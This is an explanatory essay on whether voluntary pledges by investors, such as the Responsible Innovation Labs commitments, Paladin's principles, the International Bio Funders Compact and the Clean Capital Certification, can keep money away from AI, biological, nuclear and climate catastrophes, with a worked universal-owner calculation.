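# Can voluntary pledges stop investors from funding catastrophic risks?

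## What an investor pledge is and where it could act

An investor pledge is a voluntary public promise by a provider of capital about what it will fund or how it will decide. Banks, pension funds and other investors have made such pledges about coal, greenhouse gas emissions and several kinds of weapon, as have a few funders of AI and biology about their own fields. These pledges usually aim to keep money away from activities that could do great harm, or at least to make investors examine those activities carefully before funding them.

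Suppose a venture fund, which buys stakes in young companies, announces that it will not back dangerous AI work. Two years later, a start-up that trains large AI models offers the fund $20 million worth of shares. The start-up's revenue is growing fast, its earlier investors have tripled their money on paper, and the offer closes on Friday. The fund's partners could decline, or they could tell themselves that this start-up has a safety team, that "dangerous" was meant to describe other companies, and that another fund will buy the shares if they don't. Can anyone hold the partners to their promise? If they keep it, will the start-up build anything different?

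### Which catastrophes pass through companies

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, up to the death of a large share of humanity or its extinction. Definitions differ on how severe the harm must be. The definition in US law is loose, requiring harm sufficient to set back human civilisation significantly at the global scale (GovInfo). *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), a study of how investors might respond to such risks, sets the minimum at the death of 10–25% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million to two billion people today.

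Investors can only refuse money to those who want it, so it matters who creates each risk. Kemp and colleagues argue that a small number of investor-owned companies are fuelling future catastrophe, and they support this with counts for climate change, nuclear weapons and AI. The counts show that the risks are concentrated in a few companies, but they are weaker evidence about ownership, since private investors may not own all of those companies.

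CDP's *New report shows just 100 companies are source of over 70%* (2017), a press release by a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data, attributes 71% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions from 1988 to 2015 to 100 producers. CDP traced 59% of the emissions to state-owned companies, 32% to companies listed on stock exchanges and 9% to privately held ones. Newer counts also give investor-owned companies the smaller share. Carbon Majors, the database behind the original figure, attributes 53% of fossil fuel and cement carbon dioxide in 2023 to 68 state-owned companies and 24% to 99 investor-owned ones. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that in 2024 states controlled 16 of the 20 largest emitters, while the five largest investor-owned companies together produced 5.5% of the total. State-owned companies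 are not wholly out of investors' reach, because they may still borrow from private banks or sell some shares to the public, as Saudi Aramco has done, but outside shareholders cannot outvote the Saudi government at Aramco.

For nuclear weapons, by contrast, Kemp and colleagues give a 2018 figure of fewer than 30 private companies involved in maintenance and development. Muñoz and Snyder (2026) give the latest count, 25, in *Investing in the Arms Race*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Most of the 25 work on the American arsenal and others on the French and British ones. Information on India and China is limited, and Russia is absent because its arsenal relies on firms that are state-controlled or that outsiders cannot identify. Even in the United States, the government is the customer, so taxpayers pay for the weapons,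 although private investors help to finance the contractors. Honeywell alone holds nuclear weapons contracts that could be worth $75 billion or more.

The private share is largest in AI. Kemp and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 39 of 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can reason across most domains as people do) were inside companies. That survey, GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found no large government projects, but it relied on public information and treated its total as a lower bound. It also counted projects equally regardless of size. A count of finished systems gives a better idea of who does the work now. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in the lead.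 The source of companies' funding can still differ by country. Quartz reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, where state guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000.

Biology is the most mixed case. Kemp and colleagues note that 23 states had or may have had biological weapons programmes over the past century, and that governments and universities pay for much of the riskiest research. They also describe a postdoctoral researcher who synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, almost single-handedly in six months, which suggests that some dangerous work needs very little capital. Companies do matter in making genes to order, where members of a single industry group hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

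No company produces natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, so investors can't prevent them by refusing to fund a producer. Money can help with detection and defence, but Kemp and colleagues rate investors' leverage over these hazards as low. They rate it as medium for nuclear war, biotechnology and advanced AI, and as high for climate change and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the "high" rating for climate change is hard to reconcile with how much of the fossil fuel industry states own.

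### The path of the money

Most of the money in the venture fund comes from asset owners, not the people who run the fund. Asset owners include pension funds, insurers, university endowments, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings. These institutions pool many people's money and pass much of it to specialists to invest.

Suppose a teachers' pension fund puts $50 million into a venture fund. Such funds are usually partnerships. The pension fund becomes a limited partner, which supplies money, can lose no more than it has committed, and does not choose the companies. The venture firm is the general partner, which finds the companies, negotiates the terms and often takes a board seat. It typically earns a yearly fee and a share of the profits, commonly a fifth. The pension fund commits its money for about ten years and cannot easily withdraw it, so it has most of its influence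 before it signs.

The start-up can raise money by selling equity or taking on debt. Equity buyers own part of the company and normally get votes, but have no promise of repayment. If the company borrows from a bank or sells bonds, it must repay a fixed sum with interest. Lenders have no vote, but they can attach conditions, and a company that wants to keep borrowing has to come back to them when the debt falls due. Banks also underwrite, which means they arrange a sale of new shares or bonds to other investors and often agree to buy whatever is left over.

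The $20 million in the funding round goes to the start-up, so the round is a primary market deal, one in which a company receives new money. If the start-up later lists on a stock exchange, the new shares it sells in its initial public offering are also primary. After that, investors mostly trade existing shares among themselves in the secondary market, and the company gets no money from those trades.

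The two markets are easy to confuse in large totals. Muñoz and Snyder found that investors held $709 billion in shares and bonds of the 25 nuclear weapons companies, nearly all in shares, and that banks and others provided about $300 billion in loans and underwriting. The $709 billion is the market value of what investors owned at the time, and the companies never received that sum. The $300 billion is much closer to money raised. Neither figure measures spending on nuclear weapons, because most of these companies also make other things.

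A pledge could act at several points on this path:

| Who decides | What a pledge could cover | Does the company get new money? |
|---|---|---|
| Pension or sovereign fund | Which managers it hires, and on what terms | Only if the manager buys newly issued shares or bonds |
| Venture fund | Which funding rounds it joins | Yes |
| Bank | Which loans it makes and which sales it underwrites | Yes, from the bank or from the buyers it finds |
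| Manager of listed shares | Which shares it holds and how it votes | Not when it buys from another investor |

The teachers' pension fund may well invest in the same company in several ways. It could own part of the start-up through the venture fund, buy more after the listing through an index fund, which buys every company on a published list, and lend to the company through a bond fund. A pledge by the venture fund would cover only the first of these. The big managers of listed shares matter because so much money passes through them. Kemp and colleagues found that five institutions held 41% of the shares in Lockheed Martin, which makes both missiles and military aircraft. A company can also pay for research out of its own profits, which doesn't require investors' consent unless shareholders can gather enough votes to object.

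### Three kinds of pledge

In an exclusion pledge, the investor promises not to fund a named activity or company at all. For example, a pledge might say, "We will not invest in any company that makes nuclear warheads or the missiles that carry them." Rules like this are common. In a survey by the investment bank Jefferies, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'* (2026), 38% of fund managers barred stakes in companies involved in making nuclear weapons, while 34% allowed investment in nuclear weaponry.

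An outsider with a list of the fund's holdings and a list of the manufacturers can check whether the fund has broken that promise. The venture fund's promise about "dangerous AI work" gives the outsider nothing to compare the holdings with. A general vow to avoid contributing to global risk, such as the investors' version of the doctor's oath that Kemp and colleagues propose, would have the same problem. Even a precisely worded pledge can be hard to check. For example, the fund could have promised to avoid any company that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power. But Stanford HAI found that several leading developers no longer disclose how large their models are or how long they trained them, and outsiders often have to estimate the computing power.

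A pledge's effect also depends on whether it excludes a whole company or only one of its activities. A bank might promise that its loan to an aerospace firm will pay for airliners, not missiles. Muñoz and Snyder treat such earmarking as close to worthless, because a loan for airliners frees the firm's other money for missiles. That seems right if the firm would have built the airliners anyway.

A process pledge governs how an investor makes decisions without ruling out any investment. For example, a fund might promise, "Before we invest in a biotechnology company, we will ask an independent expert to assess how others could misuse its work." The fund could then read an alarming assessment and still invest without breaking the pledge. It would break the pledge only by skipping the assessment, and few people outside the fund would know. If the fund also promises to publish each assessment,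 journalists and clients can notice when one is missing.

A target pledge commits the investor to a result for its whole portfolio by a set date. Net-zero pledges for 2050 are the most familiar example. A smaller, hypothetical one might read: "By 2040 we will halve the greenhouse gas emissions of the companies we own, compared with 2025." In 2030, people may suspect that the investor will miss this target, but nobody can show that it has broken the pledge, and by 2040 the people who signed it may have retired. Interim targets allow an earlier check. The investor can also meet the target by selling its highest-emitting holdings to somebody else, which changes its portfolio but may not change the companies. It also matters which emissions the target counts. About 90% of the emissions in CDP's database come from customers burning the fuel, and the rest come from the producers' own operations,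 so an investor in oil companies could meet a target that covers only operations and leaves out most of the emissions.

How much outsiders can see depends on the investor as well as on the pledge's wording. Muñoz and Snyder could name 301 financial institutions because many large holdings and loans appear in annual reports, regulatory filings, pension fund disclosures and commercial databases, though both warn that these sources have gaps. Private venture funds generally leave fewer public records, and outsiders may learn of a stake only when the start-up announces its investors.

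### What "bound" can mean

Whether a pledge binds an investor depends on who could do something about a breach, and there are four different possible answers. The earlier example of the venture fund, which has now just bought its $20 million of shares, illustrates them.

A duty imposed by a legislature or regulator binds a fund whether or not the fund agreed to it. An investor pledge, by definition, starts out without this legal backing. The law may apply later, for instance if a government bans the financing that the fund pledged to avoid, or if the fund won clients with a promise it did not mean to keep.

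A contract binds the investment fund only to those who signed it. If the teachers' pension fund had insisted on an AI exclusion in the partnership agreement, it could now go to court over the breach or use whatever remedy the agreement provides. A campaigner who read the same exclusion on the investment fund's website normally could not, however clear the breach.

If a fund made its pledge alongside other investors, they can hold the fund to it. They can demand an explanation, suspend the fund or expel it from the group. Their power depends on whether the fund values its membership and whether they are willing to act, which is less likely if some of them wanted to invest in the same funding round.

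Reputation constrains the fund because it needs the good opinion of everyone else it deals with, such as future clients, the founders of other start-ups and potential hires. Kemp and colleagues say that only individual conscience and public opinion can enforce investors' ethical duties in general. For public opinion to work, someone must first find out about the purchase and then persuade others that this start-up's work was the dangerous kind.

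## What funders of AI and biology have pledged so far

Funders of AI and biology have published at least four pledges in recent years. In three, the signatories promise mainly to look into the safety of what they fund. In the fourth, venture firms clearly exclude money from China, Russia and other American adversaries, but this mostly limits who may invest in the funds. None of the four rules out funding a named activity that could cause a global catastrophe, such as making a dangerous virus spread more easily between people.

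### The Responsible Innovation Labs commitments

On 14 November 2023, Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a non-profit group of technology investors and executives, launched a set of voluntary commitments for AI start-ups and the investors who back them. Hemant Taneja, the head of the venture firm General Catalyst, had co-founded the group. The five headings, which appear in Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab*, a newsletter article, amount to these promises:

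1. Get the whole organisation to support responsible AI.
2. Earn people's trust by being open about the company's AI.
3. Forecast the technology's risks and benefits.
4. Audit and test products to make sure they are safe.
5. Keep improving these practices.

These are mostly tasks for a start-up, which the investor encourages. Suppose the venture fund from the earlier example had signed before it bought its $20 million of shares. If the start-up forecast that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, that forecast would satisfy the third commitment, and the fund could still buy the shares. The fourth commitment is more demanding, but its heading sets no standard of safety, and it includes no promise to withhold money from a company that fails its tests.

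Early descriptions of RIL's protocol made it sound stricter. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview*, written before the launch, called it an "accountability mechanism" for start-ups and investors. Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023) reported in October that signatories would disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits. A month later, InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) reported that the standards were not binding and that investors and start-ups would have to enforce them on themselves. Auditing remained as the fourth commitment, but as a test of the start-ups' products. Either RIL softened its plan or Fortune overstated how firm it was.

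Gaurab Bansal, RIL's executive director, expected founders and investors to hold each other to the commitments. In the example, neither side has much reason to. The start-up's founders want the fund's $20 million and are unlikely to complain that it asked too few questions about safety. The fund wants its shares in the start-up to rise in value, so it would gain nothing by publicising the company's failings.

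The US Commerce Department gave the pledge some official support. Fortune described a joint effort with the department, but a senior official said in Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) that it had "provided feedback" about its priorities. The official also hoped that voluntary commitments could serve as a bridge to regulation. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary and a former venture capitalist, attended the launch in San Francisco and argued there that promises from the biggest AI companies were not enough, according to Government Technology's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing*. The same report noted that the pledge had no clear enforcement mechanism, so even with the department's support there was no evident way to hold signatories to their word.

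Counts of the signatories differ, partly because they include different groups. InvestmentNews and Axios reported 35 investors at launch, while Government Technology reported RIL's own figure as 35 "companies and investor groups". The news site PYMNTS counted more than 40 venture firms. In early 2024, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler put the total at over 100, including venture funds and others in the technology industry. Start-ups could also sign, so the rise from 35 to over 100 does not mean that the number of investors tripled.

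The signatories included large firms such as General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Bain Capital and Lux Capital, but many of the biggest AI investors seem to have stayed away. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) covers ten venture firms and two start-up accelerators, all American and among the most active investors in generative AI. Only three of the 12 mentioned a public commitment to consider responsible technology when they invest. Journalists covering RIL's launch named just two of the 12, General Catalyst and Insight Partners, as signatories, but did not print the full list.

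Andreessen Horowitz, also among Amnesty's 12, was openly hostile. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen responded to the announcement with "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). PYMNTS reported that some people in the field pulled out of meetings with venture firms, fearing that such statements would endanger open-source AI research and lead to regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the largest companies. The fear had some basis, since RIL had said that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its effort and were helping to write the protocol. But an unenforced pledge gives a large company little protection unless it later becomes a model for law.

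Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, attacked the fourth commitment, arguing that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to would probably reduce safety. This is a good objection to the word "ensure" but a weaker one to testing, which can find some dangers without proving that none are left. Other critics doubted that venture investors could audit AI models at all. That doubt is harder to answer, because a fund that can't judge a start-up's tests has to trust the start-up's account of the results.

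One chief executive thanked RIL for a "very helpful list to not accept money from". Taneja replied the next day that open-source AI was important, and that the commitments concerned companies' internal governance and should not be confused with regulation. Nobody seems to have counted the cancelled meetings, and the commercial damage may have been slight. Still, the episode suggests that even a loose pledge can hurt an investor's business when founders can choose among several funds that want shares in their start-up.

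The supporters had commercial motives. Shahin Farshchi, a partner at Lux Capital, told Axios that his firm wanted people to adopt AI broadly, which would happen if they felt comfortable with it. The need for customers' trust gives a start-up a reason to fix a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less reason to address a danger that customers never see, such as a model that would help a stranger make a weapon.

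No signatory appears to have published a report on whether it kept the commitments. Lowenstein Sandler had predicted that signatories would ask start-ups for risk forecasts, testing protocols and evidence of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Signatories may have done so privately, but there is no public record of it. Responsible Innovation Labs ended its weekly AI newsletter in March 2024 and then posted only occasionally, on subjects such as elections and the future of technology. No post up to September 2025 has a title that mentions a review of the pledge. By then the group was coaching founders and preparing a summit for them, according to the Startups and Society Initiative, which had merged into it. There is no public sign that the commitments were still in use in 2026, although nobody seems to have formally ended them.

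### Paladin's investment principles

A second group of investors wrote a longer and more specific text. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* has 14 commitments and 21 signatories, including the NATO Innovation Fund. Most signatories are venture firms with an interest in cybersecurity or defence. They promise to ensure that their companies protect themselves against cyber attacks, obey American sanctions and test AI models robustly. The companies must also look for "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" in their software, reduce the risk and share information about it. Emergent capabilities are abilities that a system's developers did not plan. This promise is the closest that either group of AI investors comes to naming a catastrophic risk.

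Most of the text, however, is about hostile states and criminals who might exploit a company's technology. The general promises about testing and safety would cover a disaster that an AI system caused without an enemy being involved.

The commitments apply only to new lead investments. The lead investor in a funding round usually puts in the most money and negotiates the terms, which the other investors then accept. If another firm led the start-up's round and the venture fund added its $20 million, the fund could ignore all 14 commitments. The commitments also would not cover shares the fund already owned. Even for a lead investment, signatories promise only their "best efforts" to achieve the goals "if at all possible".

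In the 14th commitment, signatories agree to avoid altogether any companies that they determine would undermine the defence, national security and foreign policy interests of free and open societies. They will do this "consistent with our fiduciary duties and investment approach". A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of someone who manages other people's money to act loyally and prudently for them.

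Suppose the venture fund leads the round and suspects that the start-up's model would help hostile states attack power grids. Its partners could decide that the company does not undermine anyone's security, since signatories judge that for themselves. They could also decide that turning down a promising investment would be unfair to the teachers' pension fund whose money they manage. The pledge's reference to fiduciary duty may change little in law, because the duty would apply anyway, but it gives the partners a respectable reason to invest. "Investment approach" is the looser of the two conditions, because each fund chooses its own approach and can change it.

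The preamble has the same problem. Signatories accept a responsibility both to seek the highest possible return and to keep technology away from adversaries and criminals, but they do not say which aim should give way when a profitable company is also dangerous.

The 13th commitment runs counter to the 14th. Signatories promise to invest in capabilities that they believe will strengthen the defence of free societies. A maker of weapons that choose and attack targets without human control could qualify. Kemp and colleagues think such weapons are among the risks that investors can influence most, so a signatory could keep this pledge by funding something that other people would want a pledge to exclude.

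The Paladin text has one practical advantage over RIL's five headings because it says signatories may, where appropriate, write the commitments into their investment agreements or pursue them through a seat on the company's board. A funding condition is a requirement that a company must meet to receive or keep an investor's money. If the example fund had made robust model testing a condition in its agreement with the start-up, it could have relied on the contract when the start-up skipped the tests. But signatories don't have to include such a condition, and any condition should let the company choose how to meet it.

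A funding condition also gives the start-up an obligation to the fund, but it doesn't make the fund's own pledge any more binding. The principles don't require signatories to report, and they include no procedure for handling complaints or expelling signatories. No signatory appears to have published an account of how it has applied the principles.

### The International Bio Funders Compact

Some biology funders have promised to follow a definite procedure. In June 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, launched the International Bio Funders Compact with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* gives as the reason that most funders do not rigorously review the biological dangers of research before paying for it, and that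 philanthropies and private investors often have few safeguards or none.

Suppose a laboratory asks a signatory for money to study how a bird flu virus might adapt to people. The compact's five commitments would work as follows:

1. Before deciding, the funder reviews the proposal for biosafety, which concerns accidents, and biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse.
2. After paying, the funder assesses whether the researchers are following good practice.
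3. The funder has a written plan for carrying out the pledge.
4. A named person or team is responsible for the reviews.
5. The funder shares what it learns about assessing and reducing risk with other funders.

This pledge only requires a process, so a funder can find serious dangers in the flu study and still pay for it without breaking the pledge. But a breach is easier to identify than with the RIL commitments, because a funder with no review, no plan and nobody in charge has plainly failed, whatever it thinks of responsible research in general.

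NTI attached a list of optional steps to the compact, some much stronger than the commitments themselves. Reviewers could compare the proposed experiment with safer ways of answering the same question, or with not funding it at all. The funder could inspect the laboratory. It could also write into the grant agreement that it will suspend or end funding after a major safety violation, which is a serious threat to a laboratory halfway through an expensive project.

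The funder can stop funding a laboratory that breaks the rules, but the compact includes no penalty for the funder, and the laboratory has no reason to object if the funder never carries out its review.

Another optional step is for funders to share records of research they have declined to support. Outsiders rarely learn about a refusal, so the records would help them see whether the reviews ever change a decision. Sharing could also make it harder for a laboratory to take a rejected flu experiment to another member without mentioning the first funder's concerns, though a funder outside the compact could still pay for the experiment.

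In August 2026 NTI listed CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund as signatories. CEPI and Sentinel Bio fund public goals and do not seek a financial return. NTI's list does not show whether the Global Health Security Fund invests for profit. No clearly commercial investor has joined, and no government research agency has either, although governments pay for much of the riskiest biology. The three signatories can make their own grants safer, but a laboratory that dislikes their conditions can apply to many other funders.

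The compact has nevertheless stayed more active than RIL's pledge. NTI planned a regular forum for funders to share their methods and report their progress, and the second met online on 9 May 2025. In the same year NTI published guidance for assessing proposals, and in 2026 it was still promoting a tool to help funders identify risky ones. CEPI has since adopted its own biosecurity policy, a step towards turning the pledge into internal rules. The compact has probably stayed more active partly because NTI staff continue to work on it. This activity does not show whether any signatory has turned down a dangerous project that it would otherwise have funded.

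### Refusing Chinese and Russian money

In December 2024 a group of American venture firms signed the Clean Capital Certification, which leaves much less room for interpretation. The firms stated that they had not raised money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and promised not to do so. *Tech venture firms pledge to spurn Chinese and Russian investors*, a Washington Post report by Tiku, Oremus and Jiménez, gives about 20 signatories. ARPU's *Private Equity Firms Pledge China-Free Investments Amidst US Crackdown*, a later summary of a Nikkei Asia report, gives 33 and adds that they will not invest in start-ups based in those countries.

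Andrew King, who leads Future Union, the advocacy group behind the pledge, called self-policing a necessary first step. Signatories vouch for their own compliance, so "certification" is a somewhat inflated term.

If the example fund had signed and then accepted $50 million from a company owned by the Russian state, it would clearly have broken its pledge. But outsiders would probably never find out, because venture firms reveal little about their limited partners, as Tiku and colleagues point out.

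Many of the firms also gave up very little by making the promise, especially any that had no Chinese investors and marketed themselves to defence start-ups. Several had invested in defence companies, whose government customers would dislike Chinese or Russian owners. Greg Castle of Anorak Ventures, an investor in the weapons and surveillance company Anduril, described the certification as a signal to founders that they could trust the firm's sources of capital. He expected it to attract founders, who had treated RIL's list as a reason to avoid its signatories.

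The pledge does not require signatories to refuse, or even disclose, money from authoritarian governments in the Middle East. That money would have been harder to refuse, since these governments were investing heavily in leading American AI companies at the time. MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates, had just joined a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI.

Future Union's *First Ever, Data-Driven Outcome-based Analysis and Ranking* (2026), which ranks privately held defence technology companies, shows that the group was still active in July 2026. There is no public sign that the group has checked a signatory's investors or removed a firm from the list of signatories.

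### What investors do without a pledge

A fund can also ask hard questions about AI without signing anything, particularly if its own investors want it to. VentureESG, a network for responsible investment in venture capital, interviewed 26 of the world's largest institutional limited partners in venture funds. ImpactAlpha reported the main finding under the title *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. These institutions could demand an AI exclusion before committing money. But being concerned falls well short of making that demand, and people who agree to an interview about responsible investment may care about it more than most.

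*Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* describes tools that the Project Liberty Institute and two investor networks, ReframeVenture and ImpactVC, developed for venture funds. At a Stanford meeting, they consulted institutions and fund managers that together represented more than $4 trillion in capital. The participants did not promise to withhold that money from dangerous AI.

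No public survey seems to report how many AI investments venture funds have refused on safety grounds, or how many partnership agreements contain an AI exclusion. Either number would be more useful than the existing evidence. Amnesty's 2023 count is more concrete than the later interviews, but it covers only the public statements of 12 firms.

### The missing exclusion

As of December 2026, no known pledge by investors in AI or biology rules out funding a named activity that could cause a global catastrophe. The newest promises come from AI companies, such as the ten principles that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed that month (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

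Before AI investors could pledge not to fund dangerous models, they would have to agree on which models are too dangerous. A clear limit is easier to set in biology, where a funder could promise never to pay for experiments intended to make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible. The Bio Funders Compact instead lets funders weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal. They can therefore support a risky experiment that might lead to a vaccine, but an outsider can't tell from the experiment alone whether a funder has broken the compact.

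| Pledge | Who signed | What it excludes | Does it name a catastrophic risk? | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Innovation Labs commitments | 35 investors at launch by most counts; over 100 funds and others by early 2024 | Nothing | Not in the five headings | The signatories | No known penalty |
| Paladin principles | 21 investors | Companies that signatories judge harmful to free societies' security, subject to fiduciary duty and investment approach | Partly: dangerous emergent capabilities | The signatories | No penalty in the text |
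| International Bio Funders Compact | CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund | Nothing | Yes: the wide spread of a high-consequence pathogen | Funders check their researchers; nobody outside checks the funders | Researchers may lose funding; no penalty for funders |
| Clean Capital Certification | About 20 venture firms at launch, later 33 | Money from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and reportedly start-ups based there | No | The signatories | No known penalty |

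## Why an investor might pledge, and what its duties to clients allow

An investor that refuses a profitable but dangerous investment gives up money, so it needs a reason to pledge. If that money belongs to its clients, as it often does, the investor may also need their consent.

### Six motives and two oaths

Kemp and colleagues distinguish six reasons why an institution might stop funding global risks:

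1. It is wrong to fund or profit from serious harm to others.
2. The law may require investors to consider some of these risks, or may do so in future.
3. A university or church that means to last for ever should not help to cause a disaster that could end it.
4. A portfolio without the dangerous companies may earn just as much, or more.
5. Regulation, lawsuits or public anger may lower the price of these companies' shares, so it is safer to sell early.
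6. A universal owner, meaning an investor whose holdings are so broad that it bears much of the harm one company does to others, protects its other holdings by preventing that harm.

Kemp and colleagues find the ethical reason the most general, because it applies to every investor and every risk. They also report that ethics, concern for reputation and the prospect of regulation have persuaded investors. Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded 16 companies on humanitarian grounds for helping to make nuclear weapons. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund gave both moral and financial reasons for selling its fossil fuel holdings. Kemp and colleagues are less sure about profit and legal obligation, and least sure about the institution's survival and universal ownership, which few campaigners had publicly used.

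This ranking partly reflects which arguments have persuaded investors, and those arguments may still be bad. Investors may also give a moral reason for selling shares that they already expected to lose value.

The evidence on profit is mostly about fossil fuels. One study that Kemp and colleagues cite found that portfolios with and without fossil fuel shares performed similarly between 1927 and 2016. Another found that leaving any one sector out of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made no significant difference over three decades. But giving up tobacco shares may have lost investors money. All of this concerns big portfolios of listed shares, where hundreds of other companies can make up for a missing one. A venture fund usually depends on a few very successful companies, so it could lose far more by turning down a leading AI developer.

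Kemp and colleagues propose two oaths, named after doctors' oaths. In the Financial Hippocratic Oath, an investor promises not to contribute to global risk through its investments. They think every institutional investor should take at least this one. In the Financial Oath of Maimonides, the investor also promises to use its money to protect the world from these risks and to create wide social benefits. Under the first oath, the teachers' pension fund from the earlier example would avoid a company that does reckless virus research. Under the second, it might also finance a vaccine factory.

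They recommend the second, more demanding oath for universal owners, institutions meant to last forever, and investors with a lot to lose in a global catastrophe. That oath therefore depends largely on the two motives they consider least proven.

### The universal owner's calculation

If an oil company's emissions lead to floods that damage shops and factories, a fund that owns part of the oil company probably owns part of the shops and factories too. The fund could make more money overall by giving up some of its oil profits to prevent the floods.

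The same reasoning can be applied to a catastrophe with some invented numbers. Suppose the teachers' pension fund has $200 billion in total, and that a holding in companies doing dangerous AI work would earn it $10 million a year more than its next-best investment. Suppose too that if every investor refused to fund this work, the yearly chance of a catastrophe that halves the fund's value would fall by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The catastrophe would cost the fund $100 billion, so the expected saving is:

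0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year

The fund would break even. If universal refusal instead cut the yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points, the fund would save $50 million and be $40 million a year better off.

But the fund controls only its own money. To find what it saves by refusing, it has to multiply the $10 million by the share of the risk reduction that its own refusal brings about:

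| Share of the risk reduction due to the fund's own refusal | Expected saving a year | Result after giving up $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | Breaks even |
| 10% | $1 million | Loses $9 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | Loses $9.9 million |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | Loses $9.99 million |

Suppose the fund supplies 1% of the money for this work and the risk falls in proportion to the money withdrawn. The fund saves $100,000 if nobody replaces its share, and $10,000 if other investors replace nine-tenths of it. A refusal with 1% of the effect of universal refusal would pay for itself only if universal refusal cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by a full percentage point, 100 times as much as in the example.

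A larger fund has somewhat more reason to pledge, because its refusal to invest removes a larger share of the money. A fund ten times as large has ten times as much to lose in a catastrophe, but it would probably also give up ten times as much profit by refusing. Even a large fund would do best if everyone else refused and it kept investing, so each fund has a reason to let the others refuse instead.

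### Doubts about the calculation

Tom Gosling's London Business School article *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (2024) sets two tests for this kind of reasoning. There must be credible evidence that reducing the risk would improve the whole portfolio's risk-adjusted returns, and investors must be able to bring about that reduction without exposing their clients to excessive costs. Gosling finds problems on both tests with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, which many net-zero pledges adopt.

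On the first test, economists broadly agree that the world gains a lot by avoiding high levels of warming. The studies Gosling reviews estimate the benefit of keeping warming below 2°C instead of 3°C at 2% to 13% of the world's yearly output in 2100. The further benefit of reaching 1.5°C is smaller, with a median of about 2%. Shareholders may see little of it because companies pay for the change now, the avoided damage is decades away, and investors value distant gains much less than immediate ones.

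Much of the damage would also fall on people whose losses barely affect these portfolios. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have more than half the world's population but provide only 8% of the revenues behind BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. Analysts at Allianz estimated that a path to net zero by 2050 would leave share portfolios 10–13% lower after ten years than governments' existing plans would. Gosling agrees with critics who think such estimates understate the physical damage. The estimates therefore give a careful trustee reason to doubt that the 1.5°C goal is good for investors, but they don't show that it is bad for them.

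On the second test, Gosling finds that investors have very little power over the climate. Universal owners mostly hold shares in listed companies, and when those companies cut production, private and state-owned rivals can increase theirs. Company directors owe their duties to their own company, so they generally can't damage its long-term prospects to help its shareholders' other holdings. Gosling therefore recommends that investors talk to companies and governments, and perhaps put up to 5% of a portfolio into projects that credibly reduce climate risk. Gosling gives much less weight to excluding companies, which weakens the case for exclusion pledges.

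A catastrophe that halves every portfolio would pass the first test more easily than an extra half-degree of warming. Gosling similarly allows that runaway warming is so harmful that trustees can adopt some climate goals in good faith. AI is a harder case because a universal owner also gains when AI benefits the other companies it owns. If the teachers' fund expects AI to raise profits across the economy, the same reasoning could lead it to invest more in AI.

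The calculation works much better if many owners act together, but joint action could reduce competition. Suppose the big funds, which own shares in several rival AI developers, press all of them to delay their next models. Customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for existing ones, as if the developers had formed a cartel. Gosling notes that Condon, a legal scholar who uses universal ownership to explain investors' climate activism, warned of harm to competition and of investors intruding on political decisions.

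Even if the funds sincerely want to prevent a disaster, they would still profit from the higher prices that a cartel seeks, and a competition regulator would find it hard to tell which result they wanted. The objection is weak against a single fund that refuses alone, but that fund saves very little by refusing.

### When no portfolio survives

In the example, the fund still has $100 billion after the catastrophe, and there are still teachers to receive pensions. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the fund would lose all $200 billion, so the expected saving from universal refusal would rise from $10 million to $20 million a year. That increase is far too small, because human extinction would count as only twice as bad as a very severe crash.

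A fund that expects regulators to shut down an AI company can sell its shares early and keep the money, but selling doesn't help if the company causes human extinction, because nobody will be left to spend it. An investor who cares only about returns therefore has no reason to avoid the shares because of extinction risk, unless avoiding them would make extinction less likely.

Kemp and colleagues point out that shareholders, churches and universities would not survive the collapse of civilisation. This is a fair argument to put to an institution that claims to plan for ever, though the institution would be a tiny part of what was lost. They also argue that investors' duties to the people they serve should extend beyond money when other pressing interests are at stake, and staying alive is surely one of those interests.

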